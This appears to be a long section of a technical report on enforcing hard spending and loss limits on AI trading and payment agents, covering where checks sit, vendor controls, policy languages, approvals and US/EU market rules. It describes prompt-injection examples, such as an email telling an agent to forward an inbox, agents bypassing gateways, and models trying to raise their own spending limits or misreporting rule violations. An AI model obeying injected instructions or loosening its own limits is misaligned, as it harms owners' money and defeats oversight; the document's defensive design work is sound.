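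An options order contains a few legs, each with a strike, an expiry date and a quantity, and code can calculate the worst loss at expiry from these. The code must read the legs themselves, since an order that the agent labels a "put spread" may contain only the sold put.

The calculation can also make human approval more useful. A person who sees only that an order will bring in $100 may not notice that a leg is missing, but would probably notice a worst loss of $9,900 where they expected $400. The study recommends that the broker calculate this figure and show it through a channel the agent doesn't control. The approval should apply only to that exact order, so the agent can't change a leg afterwards.

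The argument for a worst-loss cap is strongest for large losses, because the cap accepts any order below it, including a spread with badly chosen strikes that will probably lose the full $400. The study therefore keeps text filters as a second layer. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* adds a check that compares every leg, strike and expiry date with a plan the agent stated before it read anything new. This check can catch a changed strike even when the worst loss stays under the cap, but it would also block an agent that changed its plan for a good reason, such as a real profit warning. An owner could let the agent submit a new plan, as long as the worst-loss cap still applies to the new order.

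## Where should the check sit, and who may change it?

Code that adds up an agent's transfers or calculates an order's largest possible loss has to run after the model makes a request and before any money moves. An order may pass through several programs in that time, and most of them could refuse it. These programs differ in who can change the rule, what information the check can use, which orders bypass them, and how much time the check adds.

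| Place on the path | Who can change the rule | What it can see | What bypasses it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The owner, but any text the model reads can override it | Everything the model reads | Any order, since the model can ignore the rule | None |
| Agent program | The developer, and the agent if it can edit the program's files | This agent's task and orders | Orders sent from another program with the same login | The time to look up the account |
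| Tool gateway | Whoever runs the gateway | All tool calls sent through it, from one agent or several | Anything the agent can do without those tools | Milliseconds, plus any lookup |
| Wallet signer | Whoever controls the signing service | All requests to spend from that wallet | Other wallets, and permissions to spend granted earlier | One request to the service |
| Broker's server | The broker, and the customer through the account settings | All of the customer's accounts at that broker | Orders at other brokers | Very little, since every order goes there anyway |
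| Exchange | The exchange | All orders sent to that exchange | Trades elsewhere | Very little |
| Smart contract | Whoever holds the owner's key | Money and transactions on one blockchain | Money held outside the contract | None beyond the wait for the next block |

A tool gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and passes on only those its rules allow. A wallet signer is the software or service that holds a wallet's secret key. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. The network's computers run it whenever someone sends it a transaction.

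Delay is rarely a good reason to leave out a check. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) found that rules running inside an agent program added milliseconds of delay. Asking a second language model is slower, taking roughly half a second or more per call by Rashie's estimate. Even that hardly matters for agents like those in *Prediction Arena*, which made a decision every 15 to 45 minutes.

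A check near the model has the most information about what the owner asked for, while a check near the money is the hardest to bypass. Fortune (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it. If the agent buys the shirt anyway, the payment records don't link the charge to the request, because each company involved can verify only the part it sees. A broker that receives an order for 100 shares can check its size but can't tell that the owner had asked only for research. The agent program could have blocked every purchase during that task.

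An owner can therefore put rules about the task near the model and caps on money near the account. If checks in both places limit purchases to $2,500 and a bug disables the one near the model, the broker still refuses an order for $6,000.

Where the password or key is stored matters as much as where the check runs. Suppose a tool gateway enforces the $2,500 cap, but the broker's password or key is stored on the computer where the agent runs. Any program on that computer can then bypass the gateway and send an order straight to the broker. If only the gateway has the password or key, the agent has to go through the gateway.

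### Coinbase's Agent Controls

The crypto exchange Coinbase (2026) announced limits for trading agents on 11 November. They run on its own servers, according to The Paypers, a payments news site, so a customer's agent can't skip them by changing its own program. Three controls were available at launch:

- A maximum size for each trade in dollars, such as $100.
- A limit on the total the agent can trade in 24 hours.
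- A loss halt called auto-stop, which the customer sets as a percentage of the portfolio.

The customer changes these settings in the Coinbase app or on its website, after logging in with a password and a second factor. The agent's trading tools can't change them, and the agent can't restart itself after a loss halt. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agent stops placing trades "until you turn trading back on in the Coinbase app".

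The earlier formula for an unlevered account shows how much these controls limit. Suppose a customer has $10,000 in crypto and sets the limits at $100 per trade, $1,000 per 24 hours and a 5% loss. If prices can fall 10% in a day and trading costs 1%, the loss is at most

0.10 × ($10,000 + $1,000) + 0.01 × $1,000 = $1,110

The agent's trades account for only $110 of this loss, so the controls do a good job of limiting the damage it can add. The other $1,000 comes from coins the account already held, which the loss halt doesn't sell.

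The calculation is less reliable for derivatives. Coinbase said in its June launch post for the agent service that crypto derivatives were already available. By November, it had not launched a fourth control, which will let customers turn off product categories. If the $100 cap counts margin rather than notional value, an agent using 10 times leverage can take a $1,000 position with each trade.

A loss halt can also block a plan the customer wanted. One use suggested in the June post is an agent that buys more when the market drops by 5%, 10% or 15%. In an all-crypto account, a 10% market drop would usually trigger a 5% loss halt. The customer would have to either set a higher threshold from the start or turn trading back on before the agent could place the later orders.

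### Circle's spending policies

Circle, the company behind the dollar token USDC, enforces limits on payments from wallets that agents operate. According to Circle's overview, each signature needs both parts of a two-part key, and the agent never has access to either part, so it can request a payment but can't sign one.

Circle's documentation describes four caps: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. They count USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC. The owner can set them for all supported blockchains, for a single one, or both, and the stricter value applies. For example, if the general cap is 200 USDC a day and the cap on one blockchain is 50, the agent is limited to 50 USDC a day on that blockchain. If the owner sets nothing, the cap is 100 USDC a month. This default is sensible because an owner who forgets to set a limit still has a low one.

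The owner can also list the recipients the agent may pay and the smart contracts it may use. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm each change to a policy.

The documentation also describes a gap in the policies, which don't cancel *allowances* that already exist. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, an allowance is a wallet's permission for another address to withdraw up to a set amount later, and that address can use it without going through Circle. Exchanges use allowances to collect the tokens that a customer wants to swap. Circle does count the full amount of a new allowance against the caps when the agent requests it, so an allowance of 80 USDC uses up 80 of the day's limit even if the swap takes only 30.

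Suppose the wallet gave an exchange an allowance of 5,000 USDC in March, and in April the owner lowers the monthly cap to 100 USDC. The exchange's contract can still withdraw 5,000 USDC. To enforce the new cap, the owner also has to cancel the old allowance.

The caps also don't cover other tokens, although the wallet can hold them. Caps like these would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer. Restricting which contracts the agent can use may cover some of these tokens. Otherwise, the owner can regularly move everything except USDC and EURC out of the wallet.

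Coinbase sells a separate wallet for agents that runs its checks in a similar order. According to Eco, another crypto company, the wallet enforces a cap on each payment and a cap on total spending during an agent's run before the request reaches the isolated machine that produces the signature.

### Smart-contract accounts with limited keys

A wallet can also enforce a cap without a company's server. In an ordinary crypto wallet, whoever has the secret key can send everything. In a *smart-contract account*, a program on the blockchain controls the money and can give each key different permissions. The owner keeps a key with full control and gives the agent a limited one, often called a session key. The limited key might work only until Friday, only for payments to one exchange, and only up to 200 USDC a day.

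A payment then works as follows:

1. The agent signs a request to send x USDC with its limited key.
2. The contract looks up the limits for that key and checks the recipient, the expiry date and whether S + x ≤ 200, where S is the amount already sent today.
3. If every check passes, the contract sends the money and adds x to S.

Step 3 is a single transaction, so the blockchain records either both changes or neither. The contract also handles requests one at a time, so two of them can't spend the same part of the cap.

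The main weakness is how little information the contract has. It can count USDC easily, but to apply a dollar cap to ETH it needs an outside price, which can be delayed or manipulated like any other reference price. It also can't read balances on other blockchains unless another system reports them. An owner who sets up the same account on five blockchains with a cap of 200 USDC a day has allowed the agent 1,000 USDC a day in total, unless they split the 200 between the accounts.

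Allowances need the same care here as they do at Circle. If the contract counts payments but not allowances, an agent can stay under the cap while giving someone else permission to withdraw far more. A bug in the contract can also be harder to fix than a bug on a server. If the owner can replace the contract's code, they can fix the bug, but anyone who obtains the owner's key can replace the code with a version that has no limits. If nobody can replace the code, the owner has to move the money to a new account.

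### Lowering a limit and raising it

An owner may want to let an agent tighten its own limits. For instance, an agent that reads about a market outage could lower its cap from $2,500 to $500 until trading returns to normal. A manipulated agent could also lower the cap, but this wouldn't let through any order that the old cap would have blocked. Raising the cap can increase the loss, so it should require the owner's approval through a channel that the agent can't reach. *I-HITL* (2026) examines how well this separation holds in practice, including whether models try to change their own spending limits when these conflict with a user's request.

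Several US banks are applying the same principle by separating passwords, activity records and critical security controls from their AI agents (Reuters, *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*, 2026). The activity records matter for limits because a daily cap relies on the record of earlier transfers.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built this separation into *Progent*, a system that controls agents' tool calls. A language model writes a list of permitted tool calls, called a policy, based on the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Before a change takes effect, an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, compares the old policy with the new one. The system automatically applies changes that only remove permissions and sends changes that add permissions to an approver.

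In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, who wants a summary of the user's recent emails posted on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs an approver's permission to read those emails and post on Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the system automatically restricts posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes the policies follows this instruction and proposes letting the agent send emails, the solver detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it.

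The test can be written as

A(new) ⊆ A(old)

where A is the set of actions that a policy allows. If every action allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one, the change is safe to apply without approval. Every other change should need approval, including a mixed one. Suppose an agent proposes to lower its cap per order from $2,500 to $1,000 and raise its daily cap from $5,000 to $8,000. This removes some permissions and adds others, so the owner should have to approve it, or the code could apply only the lower cap.

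A higher number doesn't always mean a looser limit, and some changes that loosen a limit don't involve its number at all:

| Setting | The agent may do this alone | The owner has to approve this |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per order | Lower it | Raise it |
| Minimum output of a swap | Raise it | Lower it |
| Approved recipients | Remove one | Add one |
| Blocked recipients | Add one | Remove one |
| Daily total | Count an extra amount | Reset the count, or shorten the period it covers |
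| Loss halt | Stop trading earlier | Raise the threshold, or restart after a halt |
| Source of prices | Require a second source to agree | Replace the source |

Tightening can also do harm. An agent that raises its minimum output too far can't sell, and one that removes its bank from the list of approved recipients can't return the money. The exemption for orders that reduce risk should therefore have its own fixed limits, which the agent can't tighten. Coinbase lets only the customer change anything, which is simpler, but an agent that detects a problem overnight can then only trade less.

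Asking for approval too often would make an agent much less useful. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy changes needed approval on AgentDojo, a set of agent test tasks that includes injection attacks. Trading may require approval more or less often, depending on how well the owner sets the initial limits. Their system can also approve every change automatically, but then the solver still detects new permissions and nothing stops them.

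An owner can raise the cap temporarily. To allow one $4,000 purchase, for example, the owner can raise it from $2,500 to $4,000 for an hour, after which the code restores the old value. The server, not the agent, should show the owner the old cap, the new cap and the expiry time, because an agent's description of its own request might leave something out. The owner can also delay every raise by a day, which leaves time to cancel a mistaken or fraudulent one but rules out urgent increases.

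### Plain code or a policy language

The simplest way to write a limit is a few lines in the programming language of the agent program or gateway:

```
if order.notional > 2500:
    refuse(order)
```

This is enough for an owner with one agent and a handful of caps. A policy language becomes useful when there are many tools or agents, because people can read and change the rules separately from the programs that use them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun's language, AgentSpec, has a fixed form for every rule. Each one names the event that triggers it, the condition to check, and what to do if the condition is true. The same cap might look like this:

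```
rule @order_size
trigger PlaceOrder
check notional_above(2500)
enforce stop
end
```

Their example is a request to send $100 to Bob. The user's son is called Bob, but a new colleague might have the same name. Before every transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, prompts the user to confirm.

A rule in this language can stop the action, ask the user, run another action, or have a language model examine its own plan, so not every rule is a hard limit. If a rule relies on the model's self-examination, a successful injection might pass that check too. For a cap on money, the rule should stop the action.

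AgentSpec lets an action go ahead unless a rule applies to it, while Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Progent's approach is safer for payments. If a developer adds a tool for bank transfers and forgets to write a rule for it, Progent blocks the tool and the developer soon notices. With AgentSpec, the agent could use the tool without a limit.

A daily cap also needs the running total, which isn't part of the tool call. An AgentSpec developer could write a condition that looks up the total in a record the agent can't edit, but that condition would be ordinary code.

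The published results are encouraging but don't test financial caps directly. Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the agents were about as useful with Progent as without it. Attacks can still succeed when the policy allows the call the attacker wants. If an agent may pay any shop up to $200, an injection can make it pay the wrong shop $200. AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, and its other tests covered household robots and self-driving cars.

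Somebody still has to write the rules correctly, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing Progent's policies by hand as error-prone. It also objects that a design in which a language model decides on policy changes through two separate prompts still depends on the model recognising malicious instructions. The solver in the design described above largely removes that dependence for later changes, provided that the approver isn't a model that reads the same text. It doesn't check the first policy, which a model derives from the user's request, because there is no earlier policy to compare it with. If that first policy allows transfers of $20,000 instead of $2,000, the solver won't catch the error.

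Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested how well a model can write rules. For household robots, 95.56% of the actions flagged by rules from OpenAI's o1 were dangerous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the dangerous actions. For a money limit, missing a dangerous action is worse than flagging a safe one, because the owner can lose money in a way they believe is blocked. The o1 model dates from 2024, so current models may well do better. But an owner who needs only a few caps can enter the numbers directly, without a model to interpret them.

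Progent lets a developer set fixed rules that apply to every task, in addition to the policy for each task. A model could then decide which tools a task needs, while a person sets the caps on money once.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

The most ambitious proposal would require a mathematical proof that each order follows the rules. In the Lean-Agent Protocol, Rashie's April 2026 design, an AI system called Aristotle translates a policy written by a firm's compliance staff into the language of the proof checker Lean 4. When the trading agent proposes an order, another program intercepts it, adds information such as the firm's available capital, and turns "this order satisfies the policy" into a mathematical statement. The order goes through only if Lean verifies a proof of that statement.

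Rashie claims that this provides mathematical certainty of compliance. That certainty covers only the step from the formal rule and the supplied numbers to the decision, not whether the rule was translated correctly or the numbers are true.

The preprint's own example of a policy shows the first problem: "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Suppose the firm starts the day with $1,000,000 available, has already spent $400,000 on trades, and the agent proposes an order for $80,000. The sentence has at least three readings:

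| Reading of the policy | Limit | Decision on the $80,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| Each trade may use 10% of the capital available at the start of the day | $100,000 | Accept |
| Each trade may use 10% of the capital still available | $60,000 | Refuse |
| All trades in a day together may use 10% of the starting capital | $100,000, already exceeded | Refuse |

Lean can check an order against any of these rules without error, but it can't determine which rule the compliance staff meant, because the English sentence isn't part of the proof.

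Rashie argues that Aristotle corrects its own mistakes. Its proofs sometimes confuse similar concepts, such as a sequence that always falls and one that may also stay level. Lean rejects the faulty proof, and Aristotle tries again. This works well when the theorem is fixed and only the proof is wrong. But a trading limit is a definition, and Lean accepts both "at most 10%" and "at most 100%" as valid. The preprint says the result is correct "relative to the formalized problem statement", which is a narrower claim than saying it complies with the firm's policy.

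A separate problem is that the check can receive wrong numbers. In the preprint's example, an agent orders 50,000 Apple shares at the market price. A market order contains no price, so the program that intercepts it has to get one from elsewhere. If the shares trade at $200 but a faulty feed gives a price of $100, the order is worth $10 million but its calculated value is $5 million, and Lean would correctly prove that the calculated value is below a cap of $6 million. A plain comparison in code would make the same mistake.

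Rashie's figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access rules, not from the trading system. Lean can probably check simple arithmetic quickly too, but looking up the account and the price may take far longer than the check itself.

For a single cap, a proof for each order therefore adds little, because the line of code that compares an order's notional with $2,500 gives the same answer from the same inputs. A proof is more valuable when it covers every possible sequence of orders. For example, Amazon used Lean to prove that in Cedar a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, whatever order the rules run in. For a trading agent, a developer could prove that no combination of new orders, cancellations and partial fills can push the total above the cap. Tests can easily miss a rare combination, such as a cancellation that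 arrives while an order is filling. The developer would need only one proof for each version of the code, and could then check individual orders with the ordinary program.

The translation still needs testing against what people meant. Rashie's plan starts with a trial phase in which the system checks orders without blocking any, so staff can compare its decisions with their own and measure how often the translation is wrong. An owner can do the same on a small scale by writing down a few orders and the expected decisions before switching the limit on. In the example, the $80,000 order would distinguish the first reading from the other two. An order for $50,000 at the same point in the day would distinguish the second from the third, because it is below $60,000 but the day's total has already passed $100,000.

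## What should be left to the model's judgement?

Even with a cap on orders, something has to decide what to buy, how much, and when to sell. An owner can split these decisions between the model and ordinary code in at least four ways. The same hard limits can apply to every split, but how much a bad judgement by the model can cost within those limits differs.

### The model decides freely inside fixed limits

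In the simplest arrangement, the model makes every decision and code blocks any order that breaks a limit. The best argument for this arrangement is that the code doesn't have to evaluate whether a trade is good. The model can use anything it has read, including facts that no formula takes as input.

Zhang and colleagues' *Prediction Arena* let six models choose the contract, the side, the stake and the exit, and they made 2,916 trades with real money on Kalshi in 57 days. The 15% cap per market limited each bet, but the models' results depended on their forecasts. Of the positions they held until the event was decided, between 15.4% and 51.9% made money, depending on the model. The same models also traded with real money on Polymarket from 9 February to 9 March, under the same cap, and lost an average of only 1.1%.

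A cap per market also leaves it to the model to notice when bets in different markets are likely to win or lose together. On 11 February, one model's account fell 9% in about five hours because several related positions settled against it. Raven-Agent's cap on contracts that depend on the same event would cover some of these cases.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field record, and covers two fleets of agents that the group built itself. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency in a contest for 21 days, guided by their owners' written strategies and five sliders for settings such as risk and trading activity. The median account ended with about half its money, and 16.2% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees and the contest periodically eliminated the weakest token, so the losses don't only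 reflect the model's choices. When the group replayed 416 situations from its second fleet with several leading models, it found no statistically clear difference in the quality of their decisions, so a better model might not have helped much.

### The model estimates and code sets the size

Raven-Agent, which Wang and colleagues presented at a workshop in July 2026, leaves only the forecast to the model. If the model estimates a probability p that a contract will pay a dollar, the contract costs q dollars, and the account holds W, the code proposes a stake of

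¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × W

Raven-Agent stakes nothing if p, the model's estimated probability, is below q, the contract's price. Otherwise it stakes a quarter of the amount given by the Kelly formula, which produces the fastest long-run growth when p is exactly right. It uses only a quarter because p is an estimate. If the model rates a 60-cent contract at 90%, Raven-Agent would stake $1,875 from a $10,000 account, subject to the five hard constraints.

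The argument for this split is that choosing a size consistently is arithmetic, and models can be surprisingly careless at it. Barton and colleagues' second fleet traded leveraged crypto contracts, mostly with simulated money. Across 6,400 positions closed in June and July 2026, the median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the wildest markets, although prices moved 5.7 times as much in the wildest. The share of positions that ended in liquidation, a forced closure when the collateral runs low, rose from 0.7% in the calmest markets to 4.3% in the wildest. Code that scaled leverage down in proportion to volatility would have cut the median in the wildest markets to about 0.9.

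Wang and colleagues tested their design by replaying archived decisions from 65 scans of the market under five different rules:

| Rule | Trades | Total stake | Return on stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every trade with an expected profit | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with more money where the model disagrees more with the market | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 each, only where the disagreement exceeds 5 percentage points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
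| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's filters and its own stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The replay risked no new money. The live account had made $53.92 in real money over 20 predictions, too few to show skill. A larger replay of 132 trades at $10 each returned 5.9%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.5% to +16.1%. The replay also applied the filters and the hard constraints together, so it doesn't show what the constraints contributed.

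The 55.5% loss points to the main weakness of this split. Code that sizes a bet from the model's estimate makes the bet largest when the model disagrees most with the market, which is also when the model may be badly wrong. In one archived case, the model estimated an 82% chance for a contract priced at 34.6 cents, and the formula produced a stake of 18.1% of the account. An attacker who can raise the estimate can also raise the stake. The stake on one contract can't exceed a quarter of the account, because the model's estimate can't exceed 100%. An owner who wants a lower maximum needs a separate cap.

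Code can also handle exits. In Barton and colleagues' second fleet, 43.2% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, but almost half of those closed at a loss. The group calculates that mechanical exit levels would have added 0.39% per position.

### Code selects and the model may only decline

In alpaca-options-agent, a hackathon project covered by *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, a rule-based gate checks each candidate trade first. The model can then decline a trade the gate has approved, but it can't propose one. Theta Desk, an agent for Indian index options, also gives its model only a veto. Both trade on paper accounts, and the study scored their safeguards rather than their profits.

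The case for this split is that even a completely manipulated model can't create an order. The model can still use what it reads, for example by declining a trade because the company reports its results tomorrow.

The study rates the worst loss that such a model can cause as "none". The account can still lose money, because a spread that the gate approves and the model accepts can lose the maximum possible amount. If the selection rules are poor, a veto can only make losses less frequent. The veto should not cover orders that reduce risk, because a model that declines a sale leaves the account exposed.

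### The model adjusts the limits

A limit chosen in a quiet month may be wrong in a crisis, and a model can read about a central bank announcement before prices react to it. *DAY_TRADER Command Center*, the web page of a trading project, describes a risk manager that widens stop-loss levels on days with major economic news, and a weekly routine that adjusts settings within bounds. This is the project's own description, not a test, and this split between fixed limits and the model's judgement has the least evidence behind it.

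Widening a stop raises the planned loss unless the position shrinks. On a $2,500 position, moving the stop from 2% to 4% below the purchase price raises the planned loss from $50 to $100. The code would have to halve the position to keep the loss at $50.

An owner can let the model move a cap within a fixed range, such as $500 to $2,500 per order, and require approval for anything above that range. The owner still has to assume a cap of $2,500 when estimating the worst case, because a manipulated model would choose the top of the range. Code can also provide much of the benefit without a model, by measuring recent volatility and lowering the cap.

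Another option is to let the agent adapt its strategy but not its limits. *quant agent*, in which another project describes its own design, has a model review 90 days of results each quarter and propose additions to the other models' prompts. Coded filters still check every order. Xia and colleagues argue that agents that adapt their strategies need robust risk boundaries.

Nobody has yet compared the four splits on the same trades, so they can't be ranked by profit. An owner can combine them, for example by letting code set the size of each trade and giving the model a veto.

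### How reliable is a risk rule in the prompt?

Wang and colleagues claim that the models in *Prediction Arena* frequently ignored their risk guidance, but the study they cite doesn't establish this. Zhang and colleagues report returns, win rates, trade counts and the largest losses, but they don't count trades that went against the guidance. The losses don't show whether the models followed it, because a model that trades only when it forecasts a profit still loses money if its forecasts are wrong.

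Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, ran a more direct test. They had Claude models quote prices to buy and sell in a simulated market for 12 minutes at a time, with no real money. The models sometimes sent an order that traded against one of their own waiting orders, which produces a trade without a real change of owner. The table shows how many sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 included such a trade:

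| Prompt | No coded check | Coded check |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Task and a one-sentence conduct reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The zeros are guaranteed because the code refuses these orders. The reminder also worked well, without detectably reducing the number of trades Sonnet completed, but it didn't eliminate the mistake. Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely made the mistake even without the reminder, and with the reminder it completed about a fifth fewer trades for no detectable benefit.

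The coded check reduced Sonnet's completed trades by about 15%. Only 16 of the check's 89 refusals were for Sonnet trading with itself. Most of the reduction came from another rule in the check, which limited how many price levels the model could quote at once and accounted for 63 refusals.

In Barton and colleagues' second fleet, the agents closely followed the leverage that owners named in their written strategy, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But a prompt that told the model to state how far the price could move before liquidation didn't change the position sizes it chose, although the agents stated the figure in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. The written strategy routinely overrode the slider for trading frequency, so the slider was not a hard limit.

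A prompt rule therefore seems worth including, especially if it contains a specific number, but it can't guarantee a maximum.

### What rules cannot judge

Suppose the owner is saving $10,000 for a house deposit due in three months, and has capped orders at $2,500. A $2,000 order for a volatile share is within the cap, but it doesn't suit the owner at all. The owner could prevent it with a list of permitted funds, but rules like this cover only the cases somebody thought of in advance.

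A price collar can't verify whether the takeover report behind an order is true. A list of approved payees can include the owner's plumber, but it can't show whether the plumber sent a particular invoice or whether the owner has already paid it.

A second model can check some of this by comparing the order with the owner's request, the invoice and other records. In *quant agent*, a model acts as risk manager and can veto or change trades. If a reviewer changes an order, the code should check the new version against the limits. The reviewer is harder to manipulate if it sees only the owner's request and the order, and not the article that persuaded the first model, but then it can't judge whether the article is true.

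Such a screen has shown a modest benefit in testing. Barton and colleagues built one from the internal activity of a small language model as it read each order. When it flagged 10% of positions, it caught 71 of the 205 that ended in liquidation, compared with 57 for a screen based on 25 ordinary measurements. Almost nine in ten of the flagged positions were not liquidated. The group calls the result provisional.

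### Approving orders one at a time

A person asked to approve a transaction may know something the model doesn't, such as that the money is for a house or that the plumber never came. Interactive Brokers' AI tool only drafts orders, which the customer then reviews and submits. TradeStation's connector also requires approval for every order. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* found such a requirement in only 3 of 26 systems.

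Approval limits how often the agent acts, but not what a single order can lose. The total loss is at most

number of approved orders × largest possible loss per order

If the owner approves five orders a day and code caps the worst loss of each at $400, the orders approved in a day can lose at most $2,000. Without the cap, one mistaken approval can be ruinous. For example, both brokers' tools can draft an uncovered call, which has unlimited potential loss, if the customer's account allows it.

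The approval also has to come from a person. The broker tastytrade's server requires a confirmation code from a trial run before it accepts an order, but the agent that requests the code can also use it.

Waiting for a person can be expensive. Wes Jackson ran an options agent on a paper account and reports that he took anywhere from minutes to an hour to answer its requests. The one delay he measured cost about $1,085. Because every position had a capped loss, he describes the human as the only "unbounded component" that week.

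An owner can reduce these drawbacks by approving exits in advance and asking only about new positions. Small purchases can also skip approval if the threshold applies to the day's total, so that an agent can't avoid it by splitting a purchase. An approval should expire after a few minutes, and the code should repeat its checks before sending the order, because the price and the account may have changed.

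### What to tell an agent after a refusal

An error message that reads only "rejected" doesn't show the model why its order failed. Zhang and colleagues' models often couldn't trade because nobody was offering contracts at their price, and the group found it hard to give useful feedback when a sound decision led to an unfilled order. The code should therefore report whether a limit blocked the order, the broker rejected it, or nobody took the other side.

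If a limit blocks a trade, the message to the agent should give the rule and the numbers. If an agent holds $2,000 of company C and tries to buy another $900, the message could read "position would be $2,900, limit is $2,500, room left is $500". The code should do this calculation because models can misjudge their own compliance. *LiveMACE* (2026) compares a program's check of agents' trades with what the agents wrote about the rules. One agent followed every rule for 30 turns without mentioning any of them. Another also stayed within the limits, but it reported violations that didn't exist and traded to fix them.

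The code can safely tell the agent the exact cap, because the bound on the loss already assumes that an attacker knows it. The model may respond by splitting the order, so a cap on single orders needs a cap on the total as well. Nandi and colleagues describe a check that refuses an order for 60 units but accepts six orders for 10 units each. A detailed refusal from a fraud filter, however, shows an attacker what to change, so the code can give the agent a general refusal and send the details to the owner. It should also avoid copying text from the order, such as a payee's name or a payment note, into its message to the agent, because that text may contain an injected instruction.

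Repeated attempts need their own limit. In the earlier example, the filter missed 1% of attacks, so an attacker with 100 independent attempts had a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the code stops the agent after three refusals, the chance falls to about 3%.

The count that triggers a block has to include refused orders. Nandi and colleagues' simulator can block an account that cancels more than 90% of its accepted orders, but it doesn't count refused attempts, so an agent that resubmits a forbidden order all day would never trigger the block. The code should also group refusals by the rule broken, not by identical order, since the model might change the quantity by one share each time.

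The number of refusals that should trigger a halt depends on the rule. An agent that exceeds a size cap and then sends a smaller order is behaving normally, so the owner can allow several such refusals. Two attempts to pay someone who isn't on the approved list may justify a halt. During the halt, the code should still accept cancellations and sales that reduce risk, or an attacker could trap the account in a falling position by provoking a few refusals.

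## What do market rules require, and what do agent systems enforce today?

An order from a customer's agent usually passes through a broker. US and EU rules require many firms that send orders to a market to check those orders first. These rules predate language-model agents and bind firms. They mainly protect the firm and the market, so an order can pass every required check and still ruin the agent's owner.

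### The US market access rule

In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, a market run outside the exchanges. It also covers brokers that let customers trade through that access. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires two kinds of financial check before an order enters the market:

- *Credit and capital thresholds.* The broker sets a threshold in advance for each customer and for itself, and rejects any order that would take the total above it.
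- *Erroneous orders.* The broker rejects orders whose price or size is outside set parameters, either one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some regulatory checks, but not financial checks, to a customer that is itself a registered broker. Neither an ordinary customer nor the customer's agent can therefore take over the broker's threshold. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

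The rule puts no duty on the customer or the agent's developer. But it makes no exception for orders that software chooses, so an agent's order should go through the same checks as a person's. If a retail broker passes its orders to another firm that is the exchange member, the wording puts the duty on that firm. The firm might then apply a single threshold to the retail broker as a whole, and that threshold would be far too high to restrain one agent.

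The rule does not cover payments or transfers from a crypto wallet, because it applies only to securities trading on an exchange or alternative trading system.

Even for shares, the rule is meant to limit "the financial exposure of the broker or dealer". If a customer has $10,000 in cash and the agent spends all of it on one volatile share, the broker has almost nothing at risk and no reason to refuse the order, because the customer has paid in full. A customer who wants to risk less than $10,000 needs a separate cap.

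The gap is wider for options. The sold put in the earlier example required $1,940 of margin but could lose $9,900. An account with $2,000 could pass the threshold if the broker measures exposure by minimum margin and has approved the customer for uncovered puts.

### The EU regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific about which controls a firm needs. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* includes rules on order size and repeated strategies.

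| Subject | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Reject orders outside set parameters | Price collars that differ by instrument |
| Order size | Reject orders outside set parameters | A maximum value and a maximum volume |
| Total exposure | A credit or capital threshold for each customer and the broker | Market and credit risk limits based on the firm's capital, strategy and experience |
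| Messages | Not named | A maximum number of new orders, changes and cancellations |
| Repetition | Reject apparent duplicates | Disable a strategy after a set number of runs |
| Emergency stop | Not named | Cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |

Neither text gives a number for any of these limits, so two firms can set caps that differ by a factor of a hundred and still comply, as long as each can justify its own.

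The EU's emergency stop, called kill functionality, cancels unfilled orders but doesn't prevent new ones, so it is narrower than a kill switch. To use it selectively, a firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. A retail broker likewise needs to label an agent's orders if it wants to cancel them without also cancelling those the customer placed by hand.

The regulation also lets a firm submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. An owner could follow a similar procedure when raising an agent's cap for one purchase.

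The regulation applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It describes an investment decision algorithm as one that determines which instrument to buy or sell, and a trading agent fits that description well. A firm that runs its own agent would therefore have to set limits on the agent's orders, positions and markets before deployment. The firm stays fully responsible even if it buys the software from someone else, and such software presumably includes a language model from an AI company.

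A firm's testing methods must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", and the firm must run the tests away from its live systems. The first requirement looks hard to meet with a language model because no set of tests covers everything the model might read. A hard limit is easier to test because its check is deterministic.

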